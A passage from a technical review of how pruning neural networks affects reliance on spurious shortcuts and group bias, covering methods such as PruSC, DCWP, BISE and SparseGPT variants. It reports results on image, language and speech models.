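−log [exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ / τ) / ∑ₐ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₐ / τ)],

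where the sum runs over the examples in the comparison and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is small when *i* is more similar to *j* than to the others. DCWP pulls each exception towards all examples of its class, and each bias-aligned example towards the exceptions in its class. A waterbird on land thus moves closer to the waterbirds on water, and the mask has to remove weights that keep them apart because of the background.

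PruSC forms the pairs by cluster. It pulls an image towards images of the same class in other clusters and pushes it away from all images in its own cluster, including those of the same class. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.1 to an image of its class in another cluster and 0.9 to one in its own cluster. With τ = 0.5 and only these two comparisons, the loss is log(1 + e^1.6) = 1.78. If the mask swaps the two similarities, the loss falls to 0.18.

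When Le and colleagues replaced the clusters with the true gender labels, worst-group accuracy fell from 89.6% to 84.8%. Grouping the images by the mistakes of an early version of the network gave only 64.9%. The clusters may separate the images not only by gender but also by other cues that go with hair colour, such as beards or age.

BISE penalises information about the shortcut instead of using a contrastive loss. It attaches a small classifier to the last hidden layer and trains it to predict the shortcut. It trains the mask to minimise the weighted classification loss plus a penalty on the mutual information between this classifier's predictions and the true shortcut, which measures how much the predictions reveal about the shortcut. BISE computes the penalty only on the exceptions because colour and digit always go together in the other images, so penalising information about colour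 there would also penalise information about the digit.

BISE gives each filter or neuron one trainable number and keeps the unit if that number is zero or more. On BiasedMNIST, the mask has only 240 entries for a network of 531,210 weights, which leaves far less room to build a new classifier than a mask over single weights does. On CelebA, BISE cut the computation for each image by 55%. With the published settings, the search takes 100 passes through the data, plus the training of the small classifier, compared with 80 passes to train the original BiasedMNIST network.

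### How far reliance fell

Le and colleagues compared PruSC with several alternatives on a ResNet-50, and the table shows the worst-group accuracy of each. "Last layer only" means retraining the last layer on PruSC's subset without pruning, while DFR uses a subset balanced with the help of shortcut labels.

| Method | Shortcut labels | CelebA | ISIC | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | No | 49.7% | 34.4% | 74.9% |
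| Last layer only | No | 67.7% | 48.8% | 75.5% |
| DCWP | No | 73.2% | 45.1% | 66.4% |
| PruSC | No | 89.7% | 75.1% | 82.5% |
| DFR | Yes | 88.3% | 77.7% | 91.5% |

PruSC removed about half of the weights and used no shortcut labels. It did nearly as well as DFR on the ISIC skin images and slightly better on CelebA. The ISIC training data had no malignant images with coloured patches, so Le and colleagues created some for testing by pasting patches onto malignant test images. PruSC improved accuracy on these images without training on any like them, whereas DFR had to train on artificial examples.

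A smaller ResNet-18 gives a more detailed view of what changed on CelebA.

| Group | Dense network | PruSC |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-haired women | 78.5% | 90.5% |
| Dark-haired men | 98.9% | 90.8% |
| Blond women | 98.9% | 89.6% |
| Blond men | 50.2% | 91.2% |

The accuracy gap between men and women almost disappeared for both hair colours, as expected of a network that ignores gender. The two groups that the shortcut had helped lost 8 to 9 points. These losses are consistent with removal, because a network that stops using a cue should lose some accuracy where that cue gave the right answer. Le and colleagues didn't measure flip rates, and real men and women differ in more than the gender cues, but this pattern is much clearer than the one ordinary pruning produced.

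PruSC also improved accuracy on the minority group for each of five other CelebA attributes. Accuracy on blond people with beards rose from 42.3% to 92.1%, although the test set has only 64 of them. PruSC was less successful with age. Accuracy on older people without blond hair fell from 90.9% to 81.4%, the lowest of the age groups. Grey hair could be a reason, as it could for the older men in Hooker and colleagues' study. Training with gender labels also reduced accuracy on this group, so pruning is not the only possible cause.

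On Waterbirds, PruSC gained only 7.6 points, and average accuracy fell from 91.5% to 89.4%. The choice of data can matter more than the pruning on this dataset. Le and colleagues cite an experiment in which retraining only the last layer on a subset of the validation set reached 92.6% on the worst group. The subset was balanced only by class, but both kinds of bird already appeared equally often on land and water in the validation set, so the background did not predict the bird.

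In Park and colleagues' tests on coloured digits, corrupted CIFAR-10 and a biased set of face photographs, DCWP beat the dense network at every share of exceptions. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy from 97.8% to 94.5%. On coloured digits with 0.5% exceptions, DCWP raised unbiased accuracy from 62.4% to 93.4%. Modular Risk Minimization, which searches for a mask with the ordinary loss, scored 61.0%, as the theory would suggest. Even with 5% exceptions, it only matched the dense network, at 95.2%. Zhang and colleagues reported larger gains with a similar share of exceptions, but they used a version of the digits on which the dense network did much worse.

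A pruned network can score higher and still rely on the shortcut. On corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% exceptions, the DCWP network correctly classified 91.7% of bias-aligned test images but only 36.0% of bias-conflicting ones, so its predictions depended heavily on the type of corruption.

### How much pruning contributed

All three methods use new information about the exceptions, so an improvement may not come from removing weights. The best comparison is with a dense network trained with the same information. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a dense network with DCWP's losses, and Le and colleagues fine-tuned one on PruSC's subset. The digits row in the table shows unbiased accuracy, and the CelebA rows show worst-group accuracy.

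| Experiment | Dense network | Fine-tuned without pruning | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCWP, coloured digits, 1% exceptions | 43.1% | 79.3% | 88.0% |
| DCWP, CelebA | 47.0% | 67.9% | 79.3% |
| PruSC, CelebA, ResNet-18 | 50.2% | 78.9% | 89.6% |

Fine-tuning without pruning produced about two thirds to four fifths of the total gain. Pruning added another 9 to 11 points in each experiment, but the mask search also gave the network more time to learn from the exceptions. Giving the dense network the same extra time would show whether the added gain depends on removing weights.

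How much of the gain comes from the data also depends on the network. On CelebA, retraining only the last layer on PruSC's subset produced 18 of the 40 points gained with a ResNet-50, but 29 of the 39 gained with a ResNet-18.

PruSC's pruning step alone lowered worst-group accuracy, from 50.2% in the dense network to 43.7% in the subnetwork before fine-tuning. Le and colleagues conclude that a biased network contains a subnetwork that uses only core features, but their subnetwork became robust only after fine-tuning changed its weights.

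The choice of mask still made a large difference to accuracy after fine-tuning. Worst-group accuracy was 89.6% with the contrastive mask but only 41.8% with a mask learned from the ordinary loss and a sparsity penalty, far below the 78.9% reached without pruning. The ordinary mask may have deleted core information that a dense network could have used, as pruning did in case (a) of the invented example. The contrastive loss helped only during the mask search. Adding it to the fine-tuning as well lowered worst-group accuracy from 89.6% to 67.7%.

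Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was highest when PruSC removed 40 to 50% of the weights, and both average and worst-group accuracy fell once it removed more than 70%. If the smaller size itself reduced reliance on gender, worst-group accuracy should have kept improving past 50%.

The DCWP results are more favourable to the subnetwork before fine-tuning. Park and colleagues plotted the activations for unbiased digits, which were grouped by colour in the dense network but by digit after pruning, with the remaining weights unchanged. The trained weights also seem to matter, because resetting them to their starting values after pruning, as Zhang and colleagues did, gave lower accuracy than fine-tuning them.

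De Moura Matos and colleagues provide the best evidence for pruning alone, because their main results involve no change to the weights. On BiasedMNIST, the dense network scored 88.9%. They then varied the loss for the mask:

| Exceptions upweighted | Penalty on colour information | Accuracy | Parameters removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 91.9% | 5.8% |
| No | Yes | 91.1% | 18.7% |
| Yes | No | 96.0% | 18.5% |
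| Yes | Yes | 96.1% | 20.9% |

Of the 7.2-point gain in accuracy, 4.1 points came from upweighting the exceptions and 3.0 from learning any mask. The penalty on colour information had almost no effect on accuracy, although it made the network a little smaller. A stronger penalty eventually lowered accuracy, because removing more information about the colour also removed information about the digit.

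Even with the penalty, the pruned network still encoded colour. A classifier fitted to its last hidden layer identified the background colour 82.1% of the time, compared with 97.6% for the dense network and 10% for random guessing. The pruned network's higher accuracy therefore came mostly from relying less on colour information that it still encoded.

De Moura Matos and colleagues didn't report what the same upweighting does to a dense BiasedMNIST network. For CivilComments, the toxic-comment dataset, they list figures from other papers for dense networks trained with group labels. Reweighting the groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.0%, and group DRO gave 80.4%. BISE raised the dense BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.6% to 80.4% by removing 26% of the neurons it could choose from, which matched group DRO, a method that changes the weights.

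But BISE needed a validation set to get that result. The search passes through many masks, and the one that scored 80.4% was chosen because it did best on validation data. The final mask scored 67.9%, so 12.5 of the 20.8 points gained depended on this selection. The final mask had also removed more neurons, 46% instead of 26%, so the search may have gone on too long. Selection mattered much less on the image datasets. On BiasedMNIST with 99% matching colours, the selected mask scored 96.1% and the final mask 95.7%, and on CelebA the final mask was slightly better.

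### Where targeted pruning fails

BISE stops working when exceptions become rare. The next table shows its accuracy on unbiased corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with DCWP's results on the same kind of data in the last column. BISE had no validation set here, so its accuracies are for the final masks.

| Exceptions in training | Dense network (BISE study) | BISE, weights frozen | BISE, fine-tuned | DCWP |
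|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.2% | 55.4% | 57.2% | 56.2% |
| 2% | 33.4% | 42.8% | 50.5% | 49.0% |
| 1% | 26.9% | 23.1% | 42.4% | 41.6% |
| 0.5% | 22.0% | 21.9% | 34.2% | 35.9% |

Pruning alone helped when exceptions to the shortcut made up 2% or more of the data. At 1% or less, all of the improvement came from fine-tuning with the exceptions upweighted. At 1%, the standard deviation over three runs was 11.4 points, so the search probably failed completely in at least one of them.

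The two fine-tuned methods finished within 2 points of each other at every level, even though one removes single weights and the other removes filters. They also train differently, with a contrastive loss in one and a penalty on shortcut information in the other. Both upweight the exceptions and then fine-tune, which suggests that these steps matter more than the details of the mask.

In a more extreme case, BiasedMNIST with 99.9% matching colours, BISE raised accuracy only from chance (10.0%) to 15.7%. Fine-tuning the pruned network on the same biased data then raised it to 60.5%. The pruned network had shown almost no sign of recognising digits by shape, so it must have learned most of that ability during fine-tuning, from about 60 heavily weighted images whose colours didn't match. Fine-tuning the dense network in the same way might work just as well, but the paper doesn't include that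 comparison.

BISE also performed poorly when the data contained two shortcuts at once. In Multi-Color MNIST, the background color on the left matches the digit in 99% of the training images, and the color on the right matches it in 95%.

| Left colour | Right colour | Dense network | BISE, weights frozen | BISE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Matches | Conflicts | 97.2% | 88.8% | 97.5% |
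| Conflicts | Matches | 30.3% | 44.5% | 71.1% |
| Conflicts | Conflicts | 5.2% | 7.7% | 13.7% |

The dense network relied mostly on the left colour. BISE reduced that reliance somewhat, but the subnetwork did worse than the dense network when only the right colour was wrong, so it had probably shifted some of its reliance to the right colour. When both colours were wrong, its accuracy was still below the 10% expected from guessing. Average accuracy over the four groups rose only from 58.2% to 60.3%. De Moura Matos and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that retraining may be the only way to make a network robust to several interacting shortcuts.

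DCWP can fail in a different way. In Le and colleagues' comparison, it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 66.4%. Their dense network classified about 99% of the training images correctly, so DCWP had to identify exceptions to the shortcut from mistakes the network made earlier in training. Le and colleagues suspect that those mistakes were a poor guide. When a shortcut is easy to learn, some early mistakes will be on images that are difficult for other reasons.

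### Penalising easy examples and editing single weights

Another approach treats easy examples as evidence of a shortcut. *SFP* (spurious feature-targeted pruning; Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) does this during training. At each step, it treats any example whose loss is below a threshold as dominated by the shortcut. For those examples, it adds a penalty on the network's last feature maps, which weakens the channels they use most. It also removes the weakest directions.

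Bias-aligned images also contain the core feature. A picture of a waterbird on water can have a low loss because the network recognises the bird, and the penalty would then weaken the channels that detect the bird. Wang and colleagues argue that a small enough penalty avoids this, because the core feature also appears in the exceptions and training on them restores it.

They tested the method on the three datasets that Zhang and colleagues had used, with images whose backgrounds were random.

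| Dataset | Dense network | Modular Risk Minimization | SFP | Trained without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullColoredMNIST | 62.2% | 81.0% | 84.3% | 94.0% |
| ColoredObject | 59.2% | 60.7% | 61.0% | 75.8% |
| SceneObject | 27.4% | 26.7% | 28.4% | 45.5% |

On digits, SFP closed 69% of the gap to the network trained without the shortcut, but it closed only 11% and 6% on the two sets of objects. The training data was also much less biased than in the DCWP and BISE experiments, with exceptions making up 10 to 40% of each training source. Success on coloured digits is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on photographs.

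Reliance on a shortcut can also be reduced without removing anything. In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) change one weight in the last layer. To choose it, they copy the network, replace the copy's last layer and train that layer to recognise the spurious feature, for example to tell water from land. They then use activations and gradients to find the connection that contributes most to this task, and change the corresponding weight in the original network.

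If *w* is the weight and ‖**w**‖² is the sum of the squared weights leading to the same output, the new value is

*r* · (−(‖**w**‖² − *w*² + 1) / *w*) + (1 − *r*) · *w*,

where *r* sets the strength of the edit. Suppose ‖**w**‖² is 1 and *w* is 0.5. At full strength, the weight becomes −3.5. At 13% strength it becomes −0.02, which is almost the same as pruning it, and at 65% it becomes −2.1, so the feature now counts strongly against the class it used to support. These two strengths are the ones that worked best on Waterbirds and CelebA.

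Worst-group accuracy rose from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds, from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA, and from 62.1% to 78.3% on MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs and the shortcut is the furniture or other objects around them. The Waterbirds result is more than 10 points above PruSC's, though the two come from different studies. It fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that these networks already recognise the bird but give the background too much weight. Changing how the last layer uses the features may be enough in such a network.

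Using the method requires knowing what the shortcut is and having labelled examples of it. Hakemi and colleagues choose the edit's strength by watching when the worst group's accuracy overtakes another group's, which requires group labels on at least some images, although they list the method as needing none. The edit also works poorly when features overlap. They could make an odd-or-even digit classifier forget most digits one at a time, but not the 3, probably because the 3 shares most of its features with the 8.

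### Removing memorised examples or named concepts

If a network memorises its exceptions instead of learning the core feature from them, removing the neurons that memorise them might help. Chenyu You and colleagues tested this in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by zeroing the one, two or three channels with the largest weights or gradients in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. Training accuracy changed by up to 11.96 points on the minority groups but at most 2.15 points on the majority groups.

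The contrast is smaller than it looks because the groups differ in size. A change of 11.96 points is 22 of the 184 training images of landbirds on water, and 2.15 points in either majority group (1,057 and 3,498 images) would also be at least 22 images. The dense network also got only 48% of the landbirds on water right during training, so it hadn't memorised most of them.

Zeroing the channels left test accuracy fairly stable, as expected if they held memorised examples. This also means that deleting them does not reduce reliance on the background, so the researchers used pruning as a training aid instead. At the start of each pass, they copied the network without the 0.01% of neurons with the largest weights or gradients. They then trained the full network to classify images correctly and to produce activations similar to the copy's when the two received different versions of the same image.

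Worst-group accuracy rose by 16.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.8 on CelebA with a ResNet-50, and by 23.8 and 9.5 with a small vision transformer. The final network keeps all its neurons, so these gains are evidence about a training method rather than compression. Matching two versions of an image could make a network more robust even without pruning, so fine-tuning against an unpruned copy would show how much of the gain comes from pruning. The researchers also chose the final version of each network by its worst-group accuracy on validation data.

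*Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise targets the most influential neurons, which magnitude pruning would usually keep. It removes neurons from one layer of a language model if they drive confident predictions that do not transfer to a new domain. This improved performance in the new domain and required only a few examples from it.

A person can also name the shortcut. *Concept-Aware Pruning for Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a senior thesis at Princeton University, adds a layer to a trained network in which each node stands for a concept people can understand. Someone chooses the concepts the network should not use and switches off their nodes. Neurons that served only those concepts no longer affect the output, so an ordinary pruning rule can find and delete them.

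On two-class image tasks, the thesis reports better accuracy for under-represented groups than with ordinary pruning, while maintaining overall accuracy. But switching off a concept changes the predictions even before any neurons are removed. Comparing the pruned network with the dense network with the same concepts switched off would separate the effect of pruning from the effect of the intervention that guides it.

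## What does pruning do to bias in language, speech and vision-language models?

Retraining a language model with billions of weights after every round of pruning is expensive, so people usually prune such models once, after training, without retraining them. Studies of these pruned models often report a change in "bias", but they use the word for two different things, neither of which is the same as reliance on a shortcut. Some measure unequal error, where the model makes more mistakes on one group's speech or text than on another's. Others measure stereotyped output, such as assuming that a woman will fail her driving test.

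### Pruning with a calibration set

Two widely used methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, run a small sample of text through the model to find out which weights matter. This sample is the calibration set. It typically comes from C4, a large collection of web pages, as Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) note in *Less Is More?*

Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the input that the weight receives:

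score = |*W*ᵢⱼ| · ‖*X*ⱼ‖.

Here *W*ᵢⱼ is the weight from input *j* to output *i*, and ‖*X*ⱼ‖ is the norm of input *j* over the calibration text. Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores and leaves the others unchanged.

SparseGPT also adjusts the weights it keeps. Its score, as given by Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026) in *Debias-SparseGPT*, is

*W*ᵢⱼ² / [(*XX*ᵀ + λ*I*)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ.

The matrix *XX*ᵀ measures how the inputs vary together in the calibration text, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The score estimates how much the layer's output would change if the weight were set to zero and the other weights were adjusted to compensate as well as possible. SparseGPT then makes that adjustment.

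An invented example shows how the calibration set can decide which kind of text pruning harms. Wanda has to delete either weight A, which is 0.2, or weight B, which is 0.5. B's input has a norm of 2 on all text, while A's input has a norm of 1 on web pages and 10 on computer code. If the calibration text is all web pages, A scores 0.2 and B scores 1.0, so Wanda deletes A, although A matters twice as much as B on code. If a share *p* of the calibration text is code, A's score is 0.2 · √(1 + 99*p*), so Wanda keeps A only if code makes up more than about 24% of the text.

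SparseGPT's correction could also shift a unit's reliance from a core feature to a shortcut. Suppose a unit computes 0.4*c* + 0.5*s*, where *c* is the core feature and *s* the shortcut, both +1 or −1, and the two always agree in the calibration text. SparseGPT can delete the smaller weight and raise the other to 0.9 without changing the output on that text. But when *c* is +1 and *s* is −1, the output changes from −0.1 to −0.9. Without the correction, deleting the weight would have given −0.5. None of the studies below tested for this shift.

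### Balancing the calibration text

Zhang (2026), in *When Compression Scores Cannot Decide*, analysed what information is lost when calibration data from different groups are pooled. Suppose that deleting one weight damages four groups by 4, 0, 0 and 0, and deleting another damages each group by 1. The average damage is 1 in both cases, so a score based on the average is the same for both weights. With *G* groups, the worst group's damage can be up to *G* times the average.

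The main experiment pruned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion weights, under 32 conditions: two methods (Wanda and SparseGPT), four sparsity settings and four calibration mixes. The four groups of text were general web text, rare code (Haskell files), rare knowledge and safety-labelled text. Zhang measured damage by the relative rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the next piece of text less well, and used the largest rise among the four groups.

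Compared with pooled C4 text, group-balanced calibration reduced this worst-group damage by 21.7% for Wanda and 31.5% for SparseGPT. In a similar comparison on the larger Mistral-7B, the reduction was 29.8%. The calibration and test passages were different but came from the same kinds of source, so the result mainly shows that including a kind of text in calibration protects the model's performance on it. The groups are sources of text, not groups of people, and Zhang states that the results do not establish demographic fairness.

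Scoring each group separately helped distinguish heavy damage from light damage. Across the 32 conditions, the per-group score had a rank correlation of 0.92 with measured worst-group damage. Among SparseGPT models of equal sparsity, the correlation was only 0.4, with four models in each comparison. A more elaborate score predicted improvements of about 16%, but the models it selected were 6.0% and 7.7% worse than two controls. Local scores can therefore suggest candidates, but each complete pruned model still needs testing on every group.

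Even that can mislead if the test sample is small. In one check, the best of ten masks was 4.87% better than the reference on the data used to choose it but 2.76% worse on new data.

Trying to protect the worst-affected group during pruning can also backfire. Zhang pruned OLMoE, a model whose layers each contain 64 separate blocks called experts, by removing 16 experts per layer over four rounds. Zhang measured damage as how far the pruned model's predictions had moved from the original's. One version chose which experts to remove in each round by the average damage across groups, and another by the damage to the worst group. On new data, the worst group's damage was 0.39 in the first version and 0.52 in the second. Focusing on the worst group had let damage to the rare-knowledge group build up until it became the worst group.

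### Abilities that fail first under any damage

The calibration set may have less influence on the order in which abilities fail. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026), Wang and Bagci damaged eight language models in seven ways. Four were random, such as adding noise to the weights or zeroing some of them. The other three were Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ, which stores weights at lower precision. Wang and Bagci scored the models on 16 short-answer tasks at increasing levels of damage.

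Within a model, tasks failed in much the same order under the three calibrated methods as under random damage (median correlation 0.875). This suggests that calibration text does not largely determine which tasks a model loses first. The result is consistent with the effect of balanced calibration, because a calibration set can change how much accuracy each task loses without changing which fails first. The shared order did not extend to long answers such as multi-step reasoning.

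Tasks failed earlier when the intact model had a smaller margin between the right answer and the best wrong one. This fits Tran and colleagues' argument that pruning hurts accuracy on examples near the decision boundary. Among facts the intact model answered correctly, those with rare answers tended to be lost first. When a damaged model named the wrong capital city, that city usually appeared more often than the correct one in a large collection of training text. Favoring common answers resembles greater reliance on a shortcut, but losing the specific fact could produce the same errors.

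Pruning also harms performance more on difficult inputs than on average. *As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) extended Hooker and colleagues' search for pruning-identified exemplars to text, again comparing 30 pruned networks with 30 dense ones. It tested eight pruning methods on BERT and a BiLSTM, an older type of language network, using four datasets.

With iterative magnitude pruning and fine-tuning, the two sets of BERT networks disagreed on 3% of sentence pairs in SNLI (a dataset like MultiNLI) at 20% sparsity, 6% at 50% and 16% at 90%. The texts they disagreed on tended to be longer and to contain harder words. In the datasets where a text can belong to several classes, these texts came from both common and rare classes, so class frequency can't explain all the uneven damage.

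Tropeano and colleagues also found that pruning reduced accuracy much more on these texts than on the whole test set. This is partly due to how they selected the texts, because accuracy can change less on texts where the vote stayed the same. Pruning may also not explain every disagreement. On a dataset of research abstracts with 54 subject labels, the BiLSTM's disagreement rate under one method fell from 41% at 20% sparsity to 28% at 90%. If deleted weights caused most of the disagreements, the rate should have risen.

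### Pruned speech recognisers

Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, studied how error differs between groups of people. Their speech recogniser passes a recording through the encoder of Whisper, a speech model, then through a small connecting network (the projector) to a language model that writes the transcript. They removed the encoder's top layers two at a time and retrained the projector from scratch at each depth. They tested the system on Fair-Speech, a set of 26,417 English recordings labelled with the speakers' ethnicity, gender, age and income.

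The table gives word error rates for Whisper Large, which has 32 encoder layers. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken.

| Layers removed | All speakers | Asian speakers | Black speakers | Gap, points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 13.7% | 27.2% | 13.5 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 13.1% | 28.1% | 15.0 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 25.2% | 16.3% | 34.3% | 18.0 | 2.10 |
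| 6 | 32.0% | 22.2% | 42.8% | 20.6 | 1.93 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 26.5% | 51.0% | 24.5 | 1.92 |

Removing two layers slightly improved the overall figure but raised the error for Black speakers, whose error was already the highest. A company looking only at the overall figure would have missed this and chosen the pruned system. The 0.9-point rise was statistically significant, but the test accounted only for variation among recordings. Kolluri and colleagues trained each system once, and training a new projector could shift the figures by itself.

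Whether pruning eight layers amplified the disparity depends on the measure. The error rate nearly doubled for both groups, so the gap between them grew from 13.5 to 24.5 points, while the ratio fell slightly. Roughly proportional damage to both groups would produce this pattern, without any disproportionate effect on features of Black speakers' speech. The larger gap still matters to users, since an error rate of 51% makes a transcript close to useless.

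Removing just two layers lowered the ratio in the smaller Whisper encoders, from 2.03 to 1.70 in the 12-layer version and from 2.16 to 2.01 in the 24-layer one. Overall error rose at once in both, so the damage was easy to see. Other groups in Whisper Large followed different patterns. The gap between men and women grew from 3.3 to 11.1 points as eight layers were removed, with more errors for men. The gap between low-income and affluent speakers grew from 5.9 to 7.2 points, while the ratio fell from 1.36 to 1.24. The age gap narrowed because the oldest speakers, who started with the most errors, lost the least accuracy.

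Further training reduced error without making it more equal across groups. Kolluri and colleagues trained the language model further with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices. Overall error fell from 21.6% to 17.7% with the unpruned encoder, but the ratio of Black speakers' error to Asian speakers' error rose from 1.99 to 2.20. The ratio rose similarly at every pruning depth, which suggests that the extra training helped Asian speakers proportionally more.

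They found no clear amplification on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. For English, the error rate rose from 11.1% to 17.8% for speakers with US accents and from 15.8% to 24.8% for those with Indian or South Asian accents, so the ratio between the groups fell only slightly, from 1.42 to 1.39. For Dutch, the ratio of error rates between Belgian speakers and those from the Netherlands stayed between 1.1 and 1.3. The Danish results don't support a conclusion because the system made too many errors and too few of the recordings had group labels.

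### One-sided summaries

A summary can be biased even if every sentence in it is accurate. Huang and colleagues had three language models, with 1.1 to 8 billion weights, summarise political tweets and product reviews. They checked whether left- and right-leaning opinions, or positive and negative ones, appeared in the summary in the same proportions as in the source. Fairness generally fell as sparsity rose to 40%, even where summary quality stayed about the same.

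They tried calibration sets that contained only one side's opinions, equal numbers from both sides, or a mixture. They chose other sets by how balanced the unpruned model's summaries were. The pruning method affected fairness more than the calibration set did. This seems at odds with Zhang's results, but the two studies varied different things. For a given task, the calibration sets described above all contained the same kind of text and differed mainly in whose opinions it expressed. Zhang compared web pages with a mix that included code, which probably activates a more distinct set of inputs.

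Huang and colleagues also proposed deleting weights with weak inputs but large gradients, meaning weights that do little to process the text but strongly affect what the model writes. The results varied by model. At 40% sparsity, with only right-leaning tweets for calibration, this method improved one fairness measure by 0.17 for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, while Wanda worsened it by 0.13. For TinyLlama, the smallest model, the method worsened the same measure by 0.26, while Wanda barely changed it.

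Human judges compared TinyLlama summaries in pairs, and the new method got the highest rating, 1,451 on a chess-style scale, ahead of SparseGPT at 1,420. That gap means the new method would win about 54% of direct comparisons with SparseGPT, a small advantage given that each method appeared in only about 30 to 40 comparisons.

### Stereotyped answers

Proskurina and colleagues tested nine language models on questions that invite a stereotype. In one, Susie and Charles are taking a driving test, and the model must choose who is likely to fail. The correct answer is "not stated". Their method, Debias-SparseGPT, calibrates on pairs of sentences that differ in the group they mention, such as "Women don't know how to drive" and the same sentence about men. If *X*₀ and *X*₁ are the inputs from the two versions, it replaces *XX*ᵀ in SparseGPT's score with

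*X*₀*X*₀ᵀ + *X*₁*X*₁ᵀ + 2(*X*₀ − *X*₁)(*X*₀ − *X*₁)ᵀ.

The last term gives extra importance to weights that affect how a layer's output differs between the two versions. The next table shows how often three of the models correctly answered "not stated" on UnQover, the larger of two question sets, after pruning removed a quarter of their weights.

| Model | Dense | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT | Debias-SparseGPT |
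|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 17.9% | 42.0% | 35.6% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 73.2% | 51.4% | 61.5% | 70.6% | 74.4% |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 17.4% | 12.2% | 20.6% | 17.8% | 21.5% |

Magnitude pruning lowered the score in all three models, while Wanda and SparseGPT raised it in Llama and Vicuna and lowered it in Qwen. The methods that need calibration data were all calibrated on sentences about stereotypes rather than the usual web text, so the Wanda and SparseGPT results may not reflect ordinary use.

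The new term pushes the pruned layer to preserve the original difference between the two versions, not to shrink it, so it should prevent pruning from adding bias but leave the dense model's bias in place. That can't explain why Llama's score doubled. Proskurina and colleagues suggest that Llama's confidence was low even on its correct answers, so a small change in the weights could alter many of them.

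The score also counts any named person as an error, even one who goes against the stereotype, so a model that has become worse at detecting missing information will score lower without becoming more prejudiced. CrowS-Pairs does take the direction of bias into account. It measures how often a model finds the stereotyped version of a sentence more likely than its counterpart. In Llama, this share was 61.7% before pruning, 60.6% after SparseGPT and 59.8% after Debias-SparseGPT, a much smaller change than on UnQover.

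Broader calibration text greatly improved accuracy on UnQover under a stricter pruning pattern that removes two weights in every four. Qwen answered only 28.5% of the questions correctly after SparseGPT and 24.9% after Debias-SparseGPT, both below the 33% expected from guessing. Adding 256 ordinary dialogues to the calibration set raised these scores to 42.5% and 47.3%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also rose, by 3.4 and 6.0 points, so at least part of the apparent reduction in bias may have come from the model regaining general ability.

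Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, looked for individual neurons that respond to demographic groups. They wrote pairs of prompts identical except for one attribute, such as "Christian" or "Muslim", and ranked neurons by the average absolute difference between their activations on the two prompts. They set the weights of the top 1 to 40 neurons to zero.

The table shows the effect on questions about religion from BBQ, a test for stereotyped answers. A positive score means the model's answers lean towards the stereotype, and a negative score means they lean against it. Half the question types give too little information to answer, and the others contain evidence for the right answer.

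| Model | Neurons set to zero | Bias score, no evidence | Bias score, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

Removing more neurons did not steadily reduce bias. The ranking uses absolute differences, so it mixes neurons that push towards a stereotype with neurons that push against it. Deleting the same five neurons from Llama-3.2-1B made one story, about a Black man and a police officer, less violent and another, about a Latino family's neighbours, more hostile. On general tests, the pruned versions of this model kept an average of 99.49% of the original scores.

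The ranking alone can detect what neurons encode, but not whether the model relies on it. Deleting the neurons tests whether they affect the answer. But Martra and colleagues report no runs with randomly chosen neurons, so it is unclear how much of the change shown in the table is specific to the neurons they selected.

### Removing dataset-specific neurons

*Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* is the study that most directly targets shortcuts in large language models. It scores a neuron by gradually scaling its weights from zero to their full values and adding up the effect on the model's most confident answer. The method uses ten examples from a benchmark to rank the neurons in every layer, tries deleting the top 5% to 40% in one layer at a time, and keeps the version that answers those ten examples best.

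For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 82.4% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and from 88.9% to 92.1% on SST2 (positive or negative film reviews). Deleting random neurons left both almost unchanged. The choice of examples mattered little, as BoolQ accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.65 points over five random draws.

These gains show that a few influential neurons were hurting performance, but not that they carried a shortcut. The researchers chose the neurons using examples from the same benchmark they tested on, and they did not change any cue in the questions. The gain on BoolQ may have a simpler explanation. The prompt asked whether the passage contained the answer to the question, but the correct response was the answer itself. A model that followed the prompt literally would answer "yes" too often, and deleting neurons that favour "yes" would raise accuracy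 without changing how the model processed the passage. Measuring accuracy separately on the "yes" and "no" questions would help to check this.

### Compressed CLIP and the missing shortcut test

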